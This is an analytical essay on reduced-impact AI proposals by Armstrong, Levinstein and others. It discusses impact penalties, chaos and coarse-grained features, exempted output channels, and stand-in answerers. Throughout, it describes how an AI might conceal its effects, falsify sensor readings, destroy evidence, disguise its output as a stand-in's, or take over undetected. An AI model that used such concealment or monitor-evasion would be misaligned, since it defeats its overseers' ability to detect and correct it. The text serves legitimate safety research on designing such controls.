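Yudkowsky said that his own example would have been much like Wedrifid's. In his version, the answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the oracle does everything it can to get them back together. A defender could dismiss Yudkowsky's earlier story, in which the answer makes someone sneeze and the sneeze prevents a hurricane, by replying that no AI could foresee the hurricane. The two newer examples are harder to dismiss because each needs only one consequence that the AI can predict.

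The refusal is the weak step in Wedrifid's example. In Armstrong's set-up, a random event might have replaced the oracle's output with a blank. A commenter pointed out that a deliberate blank then carries no penalty, provided that someone incinerates all traces of the AI's reasoning. The researchers may well suspect that their question touched on something important, but they would suspect the same after an accidental blank, so the suspicion adds nothing to R. If the 45 in the table becomes 0, refusing scores 0, which is better than the explosion's score. Wedrifid's example is therefore strong when people could learn something from the oracle's silence, but much weaker when that silence looks exactly like a failed signal.

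### The wanted effect is also a trace

Nobody would build an AI just to stay silent, even though silence is safe. People give an AI a task because they want it to change something, and that change is evidence that the AI was on. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an asteroid on course for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI assigned to aim the laser would not aim it, because deflecting the asteroid would be too large an impact.

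*Low impact* lists effects of a cancer cure that its designers would accept: people notice that they are well, hospital incomes fall, and the population grows. It also considers using a low-impact AI to make a later AI catastrophe less likely. If that works, the effect is enormous, because it prevents many galaxies from being turned into paperclips. The AI would then have a reason to choose the version of the plan least likely to succeed, or to restore the old probability of catastrophe in some other way. The article gives the example of an AI that does this by setting up random generators of hostile AIs.

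One fix is to exempt whatever follows from completing the task, but this could also exempt disasters. Once the cars are pink, the AI would incur no penalty for the consequences of their being pink, so it could let the owners notice. But if the pink paint consists of self-replicating nanomachines that go on to consume the biosphere, their spread follows from the finished job just as the owners' surprise does. Designers could specify that only the spread is bad, but that is the kind of value judgement they had hoped to avoid.

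Yudkowsky looks for a rule that separates them without appealing to values. Most ways of painting a car pink lead the owner to notice, while only a few leave behind paint that replicates. The rule could therefore exempt the consequences that most ways of doing the task share. He doubts this is the real distinction. If people tell an AI to shut down a nuclear power plant, they want it to err on the side of preventing any release of radioactivity, not to release the amount typical of such shutdowns. The rule also needs a rigorous way to count "most" ways of doing something, which nobody has supplied.

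His fallback is more practical. People could write a short list of acceptable consequences for each task, such as patients feeling healthier and more people being alive to use resources, and let the AI minimise everything else. Or the AI could show its operators every large impact of a plan, sorted by size, before it acts. Both bring human judgement back in, though only for a few effects at a time, and both give the AI a reason to manipulate that judgement. It no longer has to cancel any effect that the operators approve, so it gains if they approve more, even by mistake. An AI that plans over several tasks may likewise gain by steering its programmers towards tasks with less impact.

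### Why doing nothing is only a partial answer

Armstrong replied in general terms, in the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, that the AI can always output nothing and that its task is easy. Together with the ceiling on u, this answers Yudkowsky's objection about nanotechnology, as long as inaction carries no penalty and a massive deployment reliably carries a penalty greater than 1.

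An easy task leaves little to gain from extreme measures. If a disciple AI can earn 0.99 by making its paperclips in the ordinary way, control of the planet is worth at most another 0.01. R doesn't have to measure a takeover accurately to deter it, since even a small deviation would outweigh that gain. But if R doesn't register the takeover at all, a maximiser will go after the extra 0.01. A commenter invoked Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once someone has a reason to game it, and warned that the AI might choose a disastrous strategy for a gain too small for its designers to notice.

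The reply works much better for paperclips than for cancer. Suppose curing cancer openly has an R of 40, because everyone hears about it. With μ at 1, this scores −39 and doing nothing scores 0. A secret cure with an R of 0.5 scores 0.5 and beats both. The AI gains far more than a last hundredth of a point from concealment here, because without it the task isn't worth doing. The option of doing nothing limits how much evidence the AI may leave behind, but within that limit the AI still gains by hiding what it did.

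Designers could raise μ until even the secret cure scores below 0, but then the AI would do nothing. If they started with a high μ and lowered it until the AI acted, as Armstrong and Levinstein consider doing, they would get the secret cure first. The secret cure beats doing nothing once μ drops below 2, but the open cure does so only once μ drops below 1/40. Whether an AI could get R down to 0.5 by concealment depends on how well it can hide from an inspector as capable as P.

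## Whether chaos and coarse comparison leave the AI anything to cover up

An AI gains by covering up a difference only if the penalty R would otherwise count it. Almost everything an AI does disturbs the world on a microscopic scale, and chaotic systems such as the weather can turn those disturbances into storms. If R counts all these effects, the AI has a reason to reverse its effects on the whole atmosphere. Defenders of reduced impact therefore want R to ignore effects that the AI can't predict and to compare worlds only on a list of chosen features.

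### The sneeze and the hurricane

In the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky imagined an oracle that answers "yes" to a question about a Turing machine. The answer makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and carefully destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

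The example depends on the butterfly effect, the tendency of small differences in a chaotic system to grow into large ones. Yudkowsky argued that sealing and sterilising the AI's box wouldn't prevent this effect, because even a switching transistor slightly disturbs its surroundings, and the disturbance spreads.

His later article *Low impact* describes the opposite danger. Suppose R measures how far the atoms in the air end up from where they would otherwise have been. Within about a year, any action will have scrambled them about as thoroughly as possible, so the weather's contribution to R is always at its maximum. The AI could then steer a hurricane towards a chosen place, or destroy a target with lightning, without any extra penalty. Tests might not reveal this, because a less capable AI would believe it affected only a few things and would try to keep those effects small. It would become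 dangerous when it learned enough physics to see that each of its actions disturbs everything.

Christiano had answered the butterfly-effect objection in the 2012 comments by pointing out that R isn't meant to measure physical disturbance. In Armstrong's design, R compares the AI's beliefs about the future given X with its beliefs given not-X. Moving some electrons one way instead of another may well change next year's storms, but it doesn't change the AI's forecast of them.

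Suppose the AI thinks Florida has a 2% chance of a devastating hurricane, whether or not anyone sneezes. The gap between the two worlds is then 0. If the AI wrecked Florida, the probability of devastation would be 1 with the AI and 0.02 without it, so the gap would rise to 0.98. The penalty therefore discourages the attack, and it discourages a deliberate lightning strike for the same reason.

The result reverses if the AI can foresee what the sneeze will do. Devastation then has a probability of 1 without the AI and 0 with it, and the AI can close that gap of 1 by wrecking Florida. Yudkowsky's story therefore works only if the AI can trace a hurricane back to a sneeze.

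### A hurricane as an odd-or-even count

Christiano used a simple model to show how much such an AI would have to know. He treated the hurricane as the XOR ("exclusive or") of a million events, which means it happens if an odd number of them occur and doesn't happen otherwise. Every event is then as important as the sneeze, because changing any one of them changes whether the hurricane happens.

Take only two events, and suppose the AI is 90% sure about each. Its guess about the count is right if it is right about both events or wrong about both, which has a probability of 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. With n events, the probability is

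(1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2.

For 20 events this is about 50.6%. If the AI changes one of the events, its forecast for that outcome falls from 50.6% to 49.4%. So an action that is certain to change whether there is a hurricane moves the forecast by only about 1.2 percentage points, and the shift shrinks quickly as the number of events grows.

| Number of events | The AI's confidence about each | Shift in the forecast when one event changes |
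|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 1.2 percentage points |
| 100 | 90% | 0.00000002 percentage points |
| 100 | 99.9% | 82 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | effectively zero |

If any one of the events is a fair coin toss, the shift is exactly zero. The third row shows that a very well-informed AI could work out a small system, but Christiano argued that real chaotic systems aren't small. A hurricane normally depends on an enormous number of independent quantum events, and no realistic gain in knowledge about each event makes up for how many there are.

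Real weather isn't an XOR, because seasons and warm seas make some forecasts much better than a coin toss. Christiano said the argument still works as long as the hurricane is sensitive enough to many inputs.

Wedrifid, whose halting-question example came out of this exchange, objected that the sneeze really does prevent the hurricane in Yudkowsky's story. He argued that the "background probability" of a hurricane exists only in the minds of people who don't know what will happen. This is true, but it doesn't help the critics much, because R is defined in terms of what the AI expects when it chooses its action, and so the penalty needs to take the AI's ignorance into account.

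The argument also doesn't depend on whether the universe is truly random. Yudkowsky was sceptical of any trick that would work in a quantum universe but not in a classical one, and Christiano agreed that the randomness could just as well be in the AI's mind. Christiano cited Yao's XOR lemma, a result from the theory of computation which says, roughly, that if a computer with limited resources can't reliably predict single bits of some kind, it can hardly do better than guess the XOR of many of them. A deterministic hurricane can therefore be as unpredictable to an AI as a random one.

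Christiano has the stronger argument about true butterfly effects. An AI whose penalty depends on its own beliefs has no reason to fill the sky with nanotechnology to cancel storms it can't foresee.

### Effects the AI can foresee

Armstrong and Levinstein adopt the same approach and illustrate it with an election. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close vote. He chooses Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed who governs, but they don't want to call it high impact, since many small things could have swung such a close result. Instead, they ask which changes could have been predicted beforehand. They count the AI's limitations as an advantage. If a feature of the world is hard to predict, its probabilities with and without the AI will be close, which helps separate accidental effects from deliberate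 ones.

On this definition, though, the same breakfast becomes high impact if the AI knows the voter well enough. Suppose it can tell that serving apricots will get Alice elected, and that the voter would have eaten biscuits if the AI had never been switched on. It can avoid the penalty by serving biscuits. If he has already eaten the apricots, it can reduce the penalty by persuading another voter to switch to Bob. A more capable AI foresees more of its effects, so it has more to avoid or reverse.

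This is why the XOR model doesn't settle the dispute. Yudkowsky answered that a single predictable butterfly effect is enough to defeat the hope that every case will resemble the XOR model, and Wedrifid's halting question provides one. Chaos mostly hides effects that nobody could have used or prevented anyway. An AI can foresee that a cancer cure will lower the death rate, that a new energy source will change the economy, and that people will talk about whatever it does, so it still gains by covering up these effects.

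In *Low impact*, Yudkowsky says that a penalty based on beliefs seems to confuse the map with the territory, and asks whether an AI could release environmental poisons so long as it didn't know who would be hurt. The answer depends on how R makes the comparison. Suppose a poison will kill a thousand people in a city of a million, and the AI can't tell which ones. If R compares each resident's chance of dying separately, nobody's chance rises by more than about 0.001. If R compares the number of deaths that week, the gap is close to 1, because a thousand extra deaths would almost never happen otherwise. A well-chosen comparison therefore detects this poison, but it would hardly register one that killed a single unknown person, because the number of deaths varies by more than that from week to week.

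The AI must also calculate the penalty using the same knowledge it uses to plan. If designers calculated R with a crude weather model to make sure that it ignored butterfly effects, an AI that planned with a better model could knowingly cause a hurricane that R did not account for. Christiano acknowledged that defining a penalty in terms of an AI's beliefs causes problems of this general kind. Designers need access to those beliefs, and the resulting system may not be stable. He was unsure whether these problems were fatal, but said they might limit the method's uses so much that it was no longer helpful.

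### Christiano's one-hour box

Christiano also described a version in which the penalty excludes even the foreseeable consequences of an answer. The AI works in a well-insulated box, and a quantum measurement, X, determines whether its actions have any effect. R compares only the world outside the box during the next hour. After thirty minutes, the operators destroy everything in the box except one register, a small piece of memory that holds the AI's answer. When the hour is over, they take out the register and read it.

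If the oracle in Wedrifid's example worked this way, it would write "yes" in the register and nothing outside would change until the hour had passed. The new technology would arrive years later, when R no longer counted anything, so the oracle would have no reason to stop it or to care whether anybody sneezed.

Christiano considered that an AI might get around this by sending out machines that hid for an hour and then took over the world. He thought this would be hard to do without some predictable effect outside the box, provided the operators really did wipe the box, and he suggested scrambling every gate of the computer with a random quantum bit. The AI could also choose its answer maliciously, and he was very sceptical that anyone could prevent that. He also doubted that designers could define "the inside of the box" or "the next hour" for an AI.

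Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure contributed anything, since designers could give the AI a goal that ends after an hour, limit its answer to a fixed number of bits and blow up the rest of the computer. He asked for a case where this simpler plan would fail and Christiano's would succeed. Christiano gave the example of an AI told to maximise the chance of receiving a reward signal, which might break out within the hour and kill everyone to secure the signal. The simpler plan gives the AI no reason to hold back, whereas R penalises the breakout because it changes the world outside.

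The measure therefore adds something, but Christiano didn't claim much for it. He called it "just a formalization of 'stay in the box'" and said he had joined the debate only to show that butterfly effects weren't the obstacle. Armstrong wanted a notion of impact that would let an AI carry out tasks, and Christiano was more doubtful that one existed.

### Sorting worlds by their features

An AI that does useful work in the open needs a different way to ignore what doesn't matter. Comparing complete worlds doesn't work, because a complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running in it. Any world that is possible given X is therefore impossible given not-X, and vice versa. If designers add up the differences between the two probabilities across all worlds, the total is always at its maximum, whether the AI makes one paperclip or dismantles the Earth.

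The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, fails for the same reason. It averages the logarithm of p/q, where p and q are a world's probabilities on the two sides of the comparison. Some worlds have a positive p and a q of zero, which makes the divergence infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein rule it out because it is infinite for every AI, however little the AI does.

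A commenter on the 2012 post suggested trying the idea in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off according to fixed rules. An AI would control a five-by-five patch, and its impact would be the number of squares on the board that ended up different. Armstrong thought this might work in theory, but that the game might be too chaotic for the count to be very useful. He also pointed out that the game isn't reversible. Different positions can lead to the same later one, so an AI could achieve something and still leave the board, a million steps later, exactly as it would otherwise have been. He wrote that in our world, chaos has to take the place of this irreversibility, and we have to use coarse-graining to measure the deviation.

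He used two gases in adjoining compartments to show what coarse-graining can safely ignore. Once someone removes the partition, the gases mix, and only their average pressure matters for predicting what happens next. If the compartments are the same size, starting pressures of 1 and 3 lead to the same result as 2 and 2. An AI that had swapped one pair for the other would have made a real difference, but that difference would have disappeared once the gases mixed.

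Armstrong's method is to write a very long list of features and treat two worlds as the same if they match on every feature. His 2012 list includes the volume of sewage pumped through every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses and the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think constraining a superintelligence would take millions or billions of such features.

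The world vector, V_w, lists the values of all the features in a world w. For a continuous quantity such as air pressure, designers divide the range into bands. All worlds with the same vector belong to one cell. No feature may depend too directly on X, so the list can't include the AI's own electricity consumption, but it can include the whole county's if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from the usual variation. A cell can then contain both worlds with the AI and worlds without it, so the comparison makes sense again.

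The penalty is

R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X)|,

where the maximum runs over all worlds w. The AI works out how likely each cell is with and without itself, and R is the largest gap it finds in any one cell.

### Testing the formula

The formula has a serious flaw, because R can be tiny even when the AI changes the future completely. Suppose that the future is equally likely to fall into any of a million cells without the AI, and any of a million different cells with it. Each cell then has a probability of one in a million in one case and zero in the other, so R is only 0.000001.

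Total variation distance gives the right answer in this test, where it equals 1. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all cells, so it ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they share no cell.

Adding features makes the flaw worse. Suppose the only feature is whether the Shanghai exchange closes higher, and the AI raises that probability from 50% to 90%, so R is 0.4. Now add 20 features that the AI doesn't affect, each equally likely to be yes or no. They split each cell into about a million smaller ones, and the gap in each is about a million times smaller.

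| Case | Largest gap in one cell | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai only, 50% raised to 90% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with 20 unaffected features added | 0.0000004 | 0.4 |
| Two sets of a million cells, none shared | 0.000001 | 1 |

With this formula, a longer list of features constrains the AI less, although it was meant to constrain it more. Given billions of features, every cell is so improbable that R stays close to zero for almost any plan. R rises only if the AI makes the future so predictable that a single cell becomes likely. Designers could compensate with an enormous μ, but they would have to work out its size from the spread of probabilities over the cells.

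Armstrong's 2012 paper *The mathematics of reduced impact* already contains an easy fix. Its measure adds up the gaps over all categories of world, which gives twice the total variation distance. Armstrong and Levinstein also mention that "softer" versions of their maximum might work, though they don't say that the strict version needs replacing.

Armstrong wanted two worlds that differ on one feature to count as entirely different, as in his story of the guard with one broken camera. Total variation also achieves this. Suppose an AI leaves a million features alone but fills the upper atmosphere with metal. If R averaged the deviations, it would come to one millionth. With total variation, the metal alone brings R close to 1.

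The drawback is that small deviations add up. Suppose there are a billion independent yes-or-no features, and the AI shifts the probability of each from 50% to 50.01%. Nobody would notice any single shift, but together they push total variation above 0.99. An AI with slight, predictable effects on many things would then get nearly the same penalty as one that had taken over the world.

### Choosing features that chaos protects

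The choice of features can prevent this. Armstrong wanted features that are unpredictable after a small change and fairly predictable after a large one, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. A few extra paperclips in a factory in another country will eventually alter the pressure, but nobody can say in which direction, so the shift in the AI's forecast is effectively zero, as in the XOR model. A billion such shifts still add up to almost nothing. But if the AI strips the atmosphere for raw materials, the forecast changes a great deal.

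The Dow Jones average can be a poor choice of measure. Armstrong imagined that the company behind the AI plans to sell its shares to the public just after publishing the results of the AI's first test. The AI might then predict how its own success would move the index, foresee a large penalty, and produce an empty output. He thought the index's volatility, meaning how much it fluctuates, might be a better choice because it is harder to predict.

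Unpredictability also makes it harder for the AI to hide its effect on a feature by controlling that feature. Yudkowsky feared that the AI would push the world onto the path it would have taken without the AI, but for the weather the AI knows only a range of possible paths and their probabilities. Suppose the pressure in Dhaka is equally likely to be above or below normal without the AI. A weather-control system that holds it above normal produces a gap of 0.5 on that feature, while leaving the weather alone produces none. To hide its control, the AI would have to make the weather as variable as before, which removes much of the point of controlling it.

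These features must be numerous, chaotic under small changes, predictable under large ones and likely to reveal an AI's misbehavior, which Armstrong called "a tall order". His main worry was that there might not be enough of them to cover every way an AI could misbehave.

### Comparing only the shape of the future

Armstrong also considered doing without a list. An AI that has taken control will steer the future towards a narrow range of outcomes that suit it, whereas a future without such an AI is open to many possibilities. Designers could therefore compare the probability distributions over future worlds with and without the AI, looking only at their shape, such as their variance and the number and height of their peaks, and ignoring which worlds are likely. The AI passes if the future is as uncertain with it as without it.

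In the test with two sets of a million cells, the two distributions have exactly the same shape, so this method finds no difference between them, even though they have no cell in common. An AI could exploit this weakness by taking over the world and then choosing at random among a million arrangements of paperclips. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a distribution might look similar and still describe a world optimised for the AI's goal, but they hope that a sufficiently thorough set of statistics would prevent this. The statistics also depend on how one measures the distance between worlds, so Armstrong and Levinstein want the result to hold for many natural distance measures.

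They suggest replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a bounded Bregman divergence, but leave open whether this would work. One Bregman divergence adds up the squared gaps, (p − q)². If the two distributions give probability to entirely different worlds, the sum is Σp² + Σq². This measures how concentrated each distribution is but not how different they are, so it amounts to another comparison of shapes.

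In 2012 Armstrong proposed a version based on the length of descriptions. If the AI has had little impact, someone with a full description of the future with the AI should need only a short addition to describe the future without it. But the shortest description of the future with the AI might be the AI's source code plus the statement that X happened. Changing one symbol would turn that into a description of the future without the AI, however much the AI had done. Armstrong therefore suggested allowing only descriptions much shorter than the source code, even if they lose some detail.

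### Places to hide

A list of features constrains an AI only on the features it includes. Two worlds that match on every listed feature count as the same, even if one has no people in it. Armstrong named this as a possible mistake of coarse-graining, along with the opposite mistake of separating worlds that people would consider practically identical.

Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI can perform even the null action, an empty output, in many slightly different ways, for instance by varying the timing of its display or the electromagnetic radiation from its circuits. If the coarse-graining treats all of these as doing nothing, the AI can choose among them to serve its other goals without penalty.

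Armstrong's general reply was that each extra feature closes off some of these options. The AI has to satisfy all the constraints at once, and Armstrong and Levinstein argue that finding a harmful way to do so should get harder fairly rapidly as constraints are added, because the number of cells grows exponentially. Three hundred yes-or-no features give about 10⁹⁰ cells. When a commenter raised Goodhart's law, Armstrong answered that measures become easy to game mainly because they are so much simpler than the thing they measure. He said designers could take more measurements than there are bits in the disciple AI's source code, but that this would guarantee nothing.

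The reply is strong if the features are really independent, but much weaker if a single method can falsify all of them, and sensors make that possible. A billion readings may reach the AI through a few networks, and anyone who controls those networks controls the readings, so the AI wouldn't need to falsify each one separately. To calculate R, it must already estimate P(V | not-X), the probability of every set of readings in the never-activated world. It can draw one set at random from that distribution and feed it to the sensors. The fake readings will have the right variation and the right relationships between features, because they come from the same model the AI uses to judge itself. Measuring each quantity in many different ways, as Armstrong asks, makes this harder as long as the AI can't reach all of the measurements.

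The alternative is to make R depend on the features themselves. Commenters doubted that designers could do this, since a program has access only to its sensors. Even if the AI left the sensors alone, it could alter itself to believe they showed the right values. Anyone who could make an AI care about the actual iron in the atmosphere would already have done much of the work needed to make it care about human preferences.

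Armstrong disagreed. He thought that, starting from standard quantum mechanics, he could define iron himself in a few weeks. Defining "the Earth's atmosphere" would also require defining position, but both were much easier to define than love. The definitions wouldn't have to be perfect, because a definition of "iron" that picked out something slightly different would still be useful as long as that was something in the atmosphere that a badly behaved AI might change. He accepted that the method would probably fail if the AI lacked a decent model of the world.

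He is surely right that iron is easier to define than love. But Armstrong and Levinstein use a wire to define the Shanghai figures so that designers don't have to define a stock exchange. In worlds without a stock exchange, the wire would carry blanks or noise, and they say that this would still sort the worlds into usable cells. Defining the exchange physically would stop the AI from setting the figures through the wire, but designers would then have to do the harder work that using the wire was meant to avoid.

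### A long list is not a proof

One commenter compared Armstrong's approach to the Open Source Wish Project, an attempt to word wishes so carefully that a literal-minded genie couldn't twist them. Armstrong argued that people who wish for immortality know what they want but can't define it, and their wording grows longer as they discover more loopholes. A list of features, he said, starts with things that are easy to define, and nobody has to explain exactly how they combine to keep the impact low. He was certain that he could find a loophole in any wish for immortality, but he "wouldn't know where to begin" with a few million constraints on nature, industry and the internet.

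The commenter replied with the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare's remark that designers can make a system so simple that it obviously has no faults, or so complicated that it has no obvious faults. Not knowing where to look for an exception is therefore a poor reason to trust a design. Armstrong called this a good point but maintained that the absence of an obvious flaw must count for something. The commenter agreed that it was better than having an obvious flaw, but saw no reason to prefer the complicated system to a simpler one.

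Both thought the question was testable. Armstrong suggested toy problems in which an AI with as many resources as possible tries to get around the constraints. The commenter preferred to use people, with one group writing a network of constraints and a more intelligent person looking for a way through. He guessed that someone three standard deviations more intelligent than the group would have about a 1% chance of success per attempt. With each attempt taking a few days, he expected the person to succeed within a year, though at one attempt every three days the chance of at least one success in that time is only about 70%. Armstrong said he didn't know what to expect, but that the person would do much better if partial success was possible.

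These numbers are guesses, and they probably make the list look better than it is. A superintelligence would be far more than three standard deviations ahead of its designers. It could also test its plans in its own model of the world and carry out only the one that worked, so it wouldn't risk being caught during failed attempts.

Armstrong conceded to Yudkowsky that the AI might use nanotechnology to control the world if none of the chosen features registered it and if R averaged the deviations. Armstrong and Levinstein grant that an AI already in control could set every feature as it liked, so R must penalise deviations during the takeover as well as afterwards. A conventional takeover would probably disturb many of the features, because factories consume power, metal and money, but a takeover by unfamiliar means might disturb none of them until it was too late. Armstrong admitted that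 his method "doesn't protect from some types of miracle science".

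## Whether exempting an output channel solves the problem

Coarse-graining lets an AI ignore effects that nobody could predict, but the effect people want from an AI is usually predictable and sometimes enormous. In the main example of *Reduced impact AI*, a comet is heading for Earth. The world's governments have built a giant laser on the Moon that could vaporise the comet, but they lack the data to aim it, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI's task goal, u, is a naive instruction to save all humans, and the AI is not seriously confined. Armstrong wants it to supply the coordinates, do nothing else and turn itself off.

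The penalty R, as it stands, rules out sending the coordinates. Suppose the Earth has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving without them and a 99% chance with them. Survival is then overwhelming evidence that the AI was on, and R is about 980,000. The AI could lower R by withholding the coordinates, or by sending them and then destroying the planet some other way. Less dramatic answers cause a milder version of the same problem, because people would still talk about them.

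### Comparing worlds that received the same message

Armstrong's solution is to let information travel freely along one route, the output channel, which could be a single wire. R then compares only futures in which the same message, O, came down that wire:

R = E'[ P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | not-X, O, B) ].

As before, S is the data in the slice of the future and B is the background knowledge. The imagined inspector now knows the message and looks for any further evidence that the AI was on.

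If the laser receives the right coordinates, it destroys the comet regardless of their source. The Earth's survival is therefore equally likely on both sides of the comparison and adds nothing to R, though anything else the AI does still counts toward it.

| What the AI does | Outcome compared | Chance with the AI | Chance without it | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends coordinates, no exemption | Earth survives | 0.99 | 0.000001 | about 980,000 |
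| Sends coordinates, message exempt | Earth survives | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Also mines the Moon, message exempt | Moon stripped of metal | 0.99 | 0.001 | about 980 |

The exemption also reverses the incentive in Wedrifid's halting example. Once "yes" is part of O, the new energy technology arrives in both worlds, so blowing up the researchers would create a difference instead of removing one. Likewise, an AI would raise its penalty if it sent a cancer cure down the wire and then killed the cured patients to restore the death rate.

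The effects of publicity also cancel out, because in the comparison world people also receive the coordinates, see the comet vaporised and thank an AI that never ran. This works only if people have no evidence except the message about whether the AI ran, so Armstrong adds a "no peeking" condition. If people would build a second AI because the first one worked, they must learn that it worked only through O. Designers could widen the exemption to cover a camera feed from the room, or even the optic nerve of someone watching. The AI would then have no reason to hide what the camera or the observer saw, though Armstrong warns that filming the AI is not safe.

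Armstrong described the result as a "no back channels for action" AI rather than a reduced-impact one. The formula puts no limit on what O contains or on what follows from it. He considered a smaller penalty for effects that pass through O, but that would bring back some of the AI's motive to suppress or cancel them.

### Why the gas has to type the message

An AI that never ran can't send coordinates, so in the comparison world they must come from something else. In Armstrong's design, if X fails, the wire is connected to an excited, noisy gas, whose random fluctuations produce a message. If the laser needs two six-digit coordinates and the gas produces digits at random, the coordinates will be right about once in a trillion tries. In principle, this matters no more than the rarity of not-X does.

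Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, found a flaw in this. Someone who knew that the signal had failed and then saw perfect coordinates would think that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had switched the AI on, rather than that the gas had typed them. If such an accident has a probability of one in a billion, it is a thousand times as likely as the gas typing the answer. The "never-activated" world therefore almost always contains the AI, just as it would if the engineers retried a failed signal.

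Armstrong therefore replaced O in the denominator with Õ, which stands for the same message with the added condition that the gas typed it:

R = E'[ P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | not-X, Õ, B) ].

The gas now accounts for the message, so the coordinates are no longer evidence of a cosmic ray, and the chance that the AI is running falls back to about one in a billion. Armstrong thought this condition was feasible because the AI understands physics. Armstrong and Levinstein's later formulas use plain O on both sides, so designers would have to restore Dewey's correction.

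A commenter pointed out that the AI could still be suspicious of the gas. Random noise has about a one in 10²⁴¹ chance of producing a particular 100-byte message. If the AI has to assume that the gas produced the message, it may conclude that something was steering the gas, such as aliens who can control chaos or the operators of a simulation. Both ideas are absurd, but far more probable than one in 10²⁴¹. An AI that thought only its immediate surroundings were simulated might not worry about destroying everything else. The commenter considered ruling out any "systematic reason" for the gas's behaviour but didn't know how to formalise this. A simpler option was to keep answers extremely short, if necessary by asking for one bit at a time.

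*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar risk for language models that predict text. Suppose someone asks such a model to continue a document, supposedly written today, that fully solves the problem of making AI safe. Because people are very unlikely to have produced such a document already, the model may infer that a malign superintelligence tricked everyone, and then predict what that superintelligence would write. The concern is theoretical, but it suggests that Dewey's problem isn't limited to gas and can arise whenever a system has to explain an output that is much too good for its supposed author.

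### Stand-ins and imitation

Designers can avoid such improbable explanations by choosing a better stand-in than gas. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a weaker AI, a chatbot, a random selection of internet messages, a whole brain emulation (a computer simulation of a person's brain) or an actual human. The human would have to be about to die or sworn to eternal silence, so that they never revealed who wrote the message. If X fails, the stand-in answers, so a coherent message is no longer a sign that the AI was on.

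If the message isn't exempt, however, Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the AI will aim only to imitate the stand-in perfectly. The imitation would be a disguise, and it would also be useless, because people could get the same answer from the stand-in chatbot directly.

They get around this by conditioning on success instead of on the message. In their example, people want stock market advice, and if their fortune has grown tenfold a year later, they announce that the AI's advice was good (event A). R then compares a world where the AI gave the advice with one where the stand-in gave it, where A follows in both.

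Armstrong (2015), in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, argues that the stand-in only has to be something that could credibly have produced the answer, so a whole brain emulation isn't needed. A chatbot trained on financial news might do, and the AI then behaves like the "luckiest chatbot". For some questions an even simpler stand-in works. If people want to know which of a thousand stocks will rise most in the coming year, the stand-in can be a program that picks one at random, which has exactly a 1/1000 chance of being right.

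Suppose the AI can name the winner 90% of the time. Without the condition, a correct pick is strong evidence that the AI was on, because its probability is 0.9 with the AI and 0.001 without it. R is about 810, and the AI could bring it down to 1 only by picking at random. Let A be the announcement that the recommended stock beat the other 999. In every world where A is true, the recommended stock was the winner, whoever picked it, so the inspector learns nothing from the pick and R can be 1. The chance of good advice rises from 0.1% to 90%, and the AI has no reason to hide it. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the AI to a "probability pump", because it makes an outcome that people might have reached by luck much more likely.

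The AI can't succeed by sabotaging the other 999 companies, since the random picker would have left them alone and the damage would count towards R. Forcing people to announce falsely that the advice was good doesn't help either. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "ensure A happens" would be a very dangerous goal, because saying that the advice was good is only loosely connected with its being good. But in the comparison world no AI is there to extort the announcement, so people who make it have normally done well. A world where the AI extorted it would look quite different from that one.

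Conditioning on A leaves a gap, because R places no limit on what the AI does in worlds where its advice fails. Designers would also need to compare failures with failures. If the stand-in is a chatbot, the AI still needs some disguise. It has to write like the chatbot because A doesn't settle the wording, length or timing of the message. The AI would have much less to imitate if the stand-in were a fixed list of stocks.

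This method works best for questions that a stand-in would sometimes answer correctly. A one-in-a-thousand pick is unusual, but we don't need aliens to explain it. Random coordinates that hit a comet would be far less likely, which brings back Dewey's problem.

Christiano suggested a simpler arrangement in a comment under Armstrong's post. In 1% of cases nobody runs the AI, and in another 1% it runs but the operators shred its output. In a further 2%, the AI and a human both write an answer, and an evaluator sees the AI's in half of these cases and the human's in the other half. In the remaining 96%, people use the AI's answer. One penalty depends on how well an imagined observer can tell whether the AI never ran or ran and had its output shredded. Another depends on how well the evaluator can tell the AI's answer from the human's.

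This clearly improves on the gas because neither world contains a message when the observer looks for side effects, so no one has to imagine how a switched-off AI could have sent one. The AI must not know in advance whether the operators will shred its output, or it could behave well only when they will. Christiano's version also works for questions without a fixed list of answers, and nobody has to kill or silence the human. But it still rewards imitation, and he wasn't optimistic about using this kind of method to prevent side effects.

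### Two AIs with half an answer each

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to produce a large effect without exempting any message. They use two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an asteroid. Event X switches Alice on, and a separate event, Y, switches Bob on. Alice's goal is to supply the correct x-coordinate with low impact in worlds where Bob is off. Worlds where Bob is on have little or no weight in that goal. Bob has the same goal for the y-coordinate, in worlds where Alice is off.

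If Bob is off, the laser misses because it has no correct y-coordinate, so Alice can supply the right x-coordinate and still leave the asteroid on course. Alice does this even if Bob is almost certainly on, because its goal ignores the worlds where Bob is on. Bob reasons the same way and supplies the right y-coordinate. Both are almost certainly on, so the laser hits the asteroid, and neither has a reason to cancel the result.

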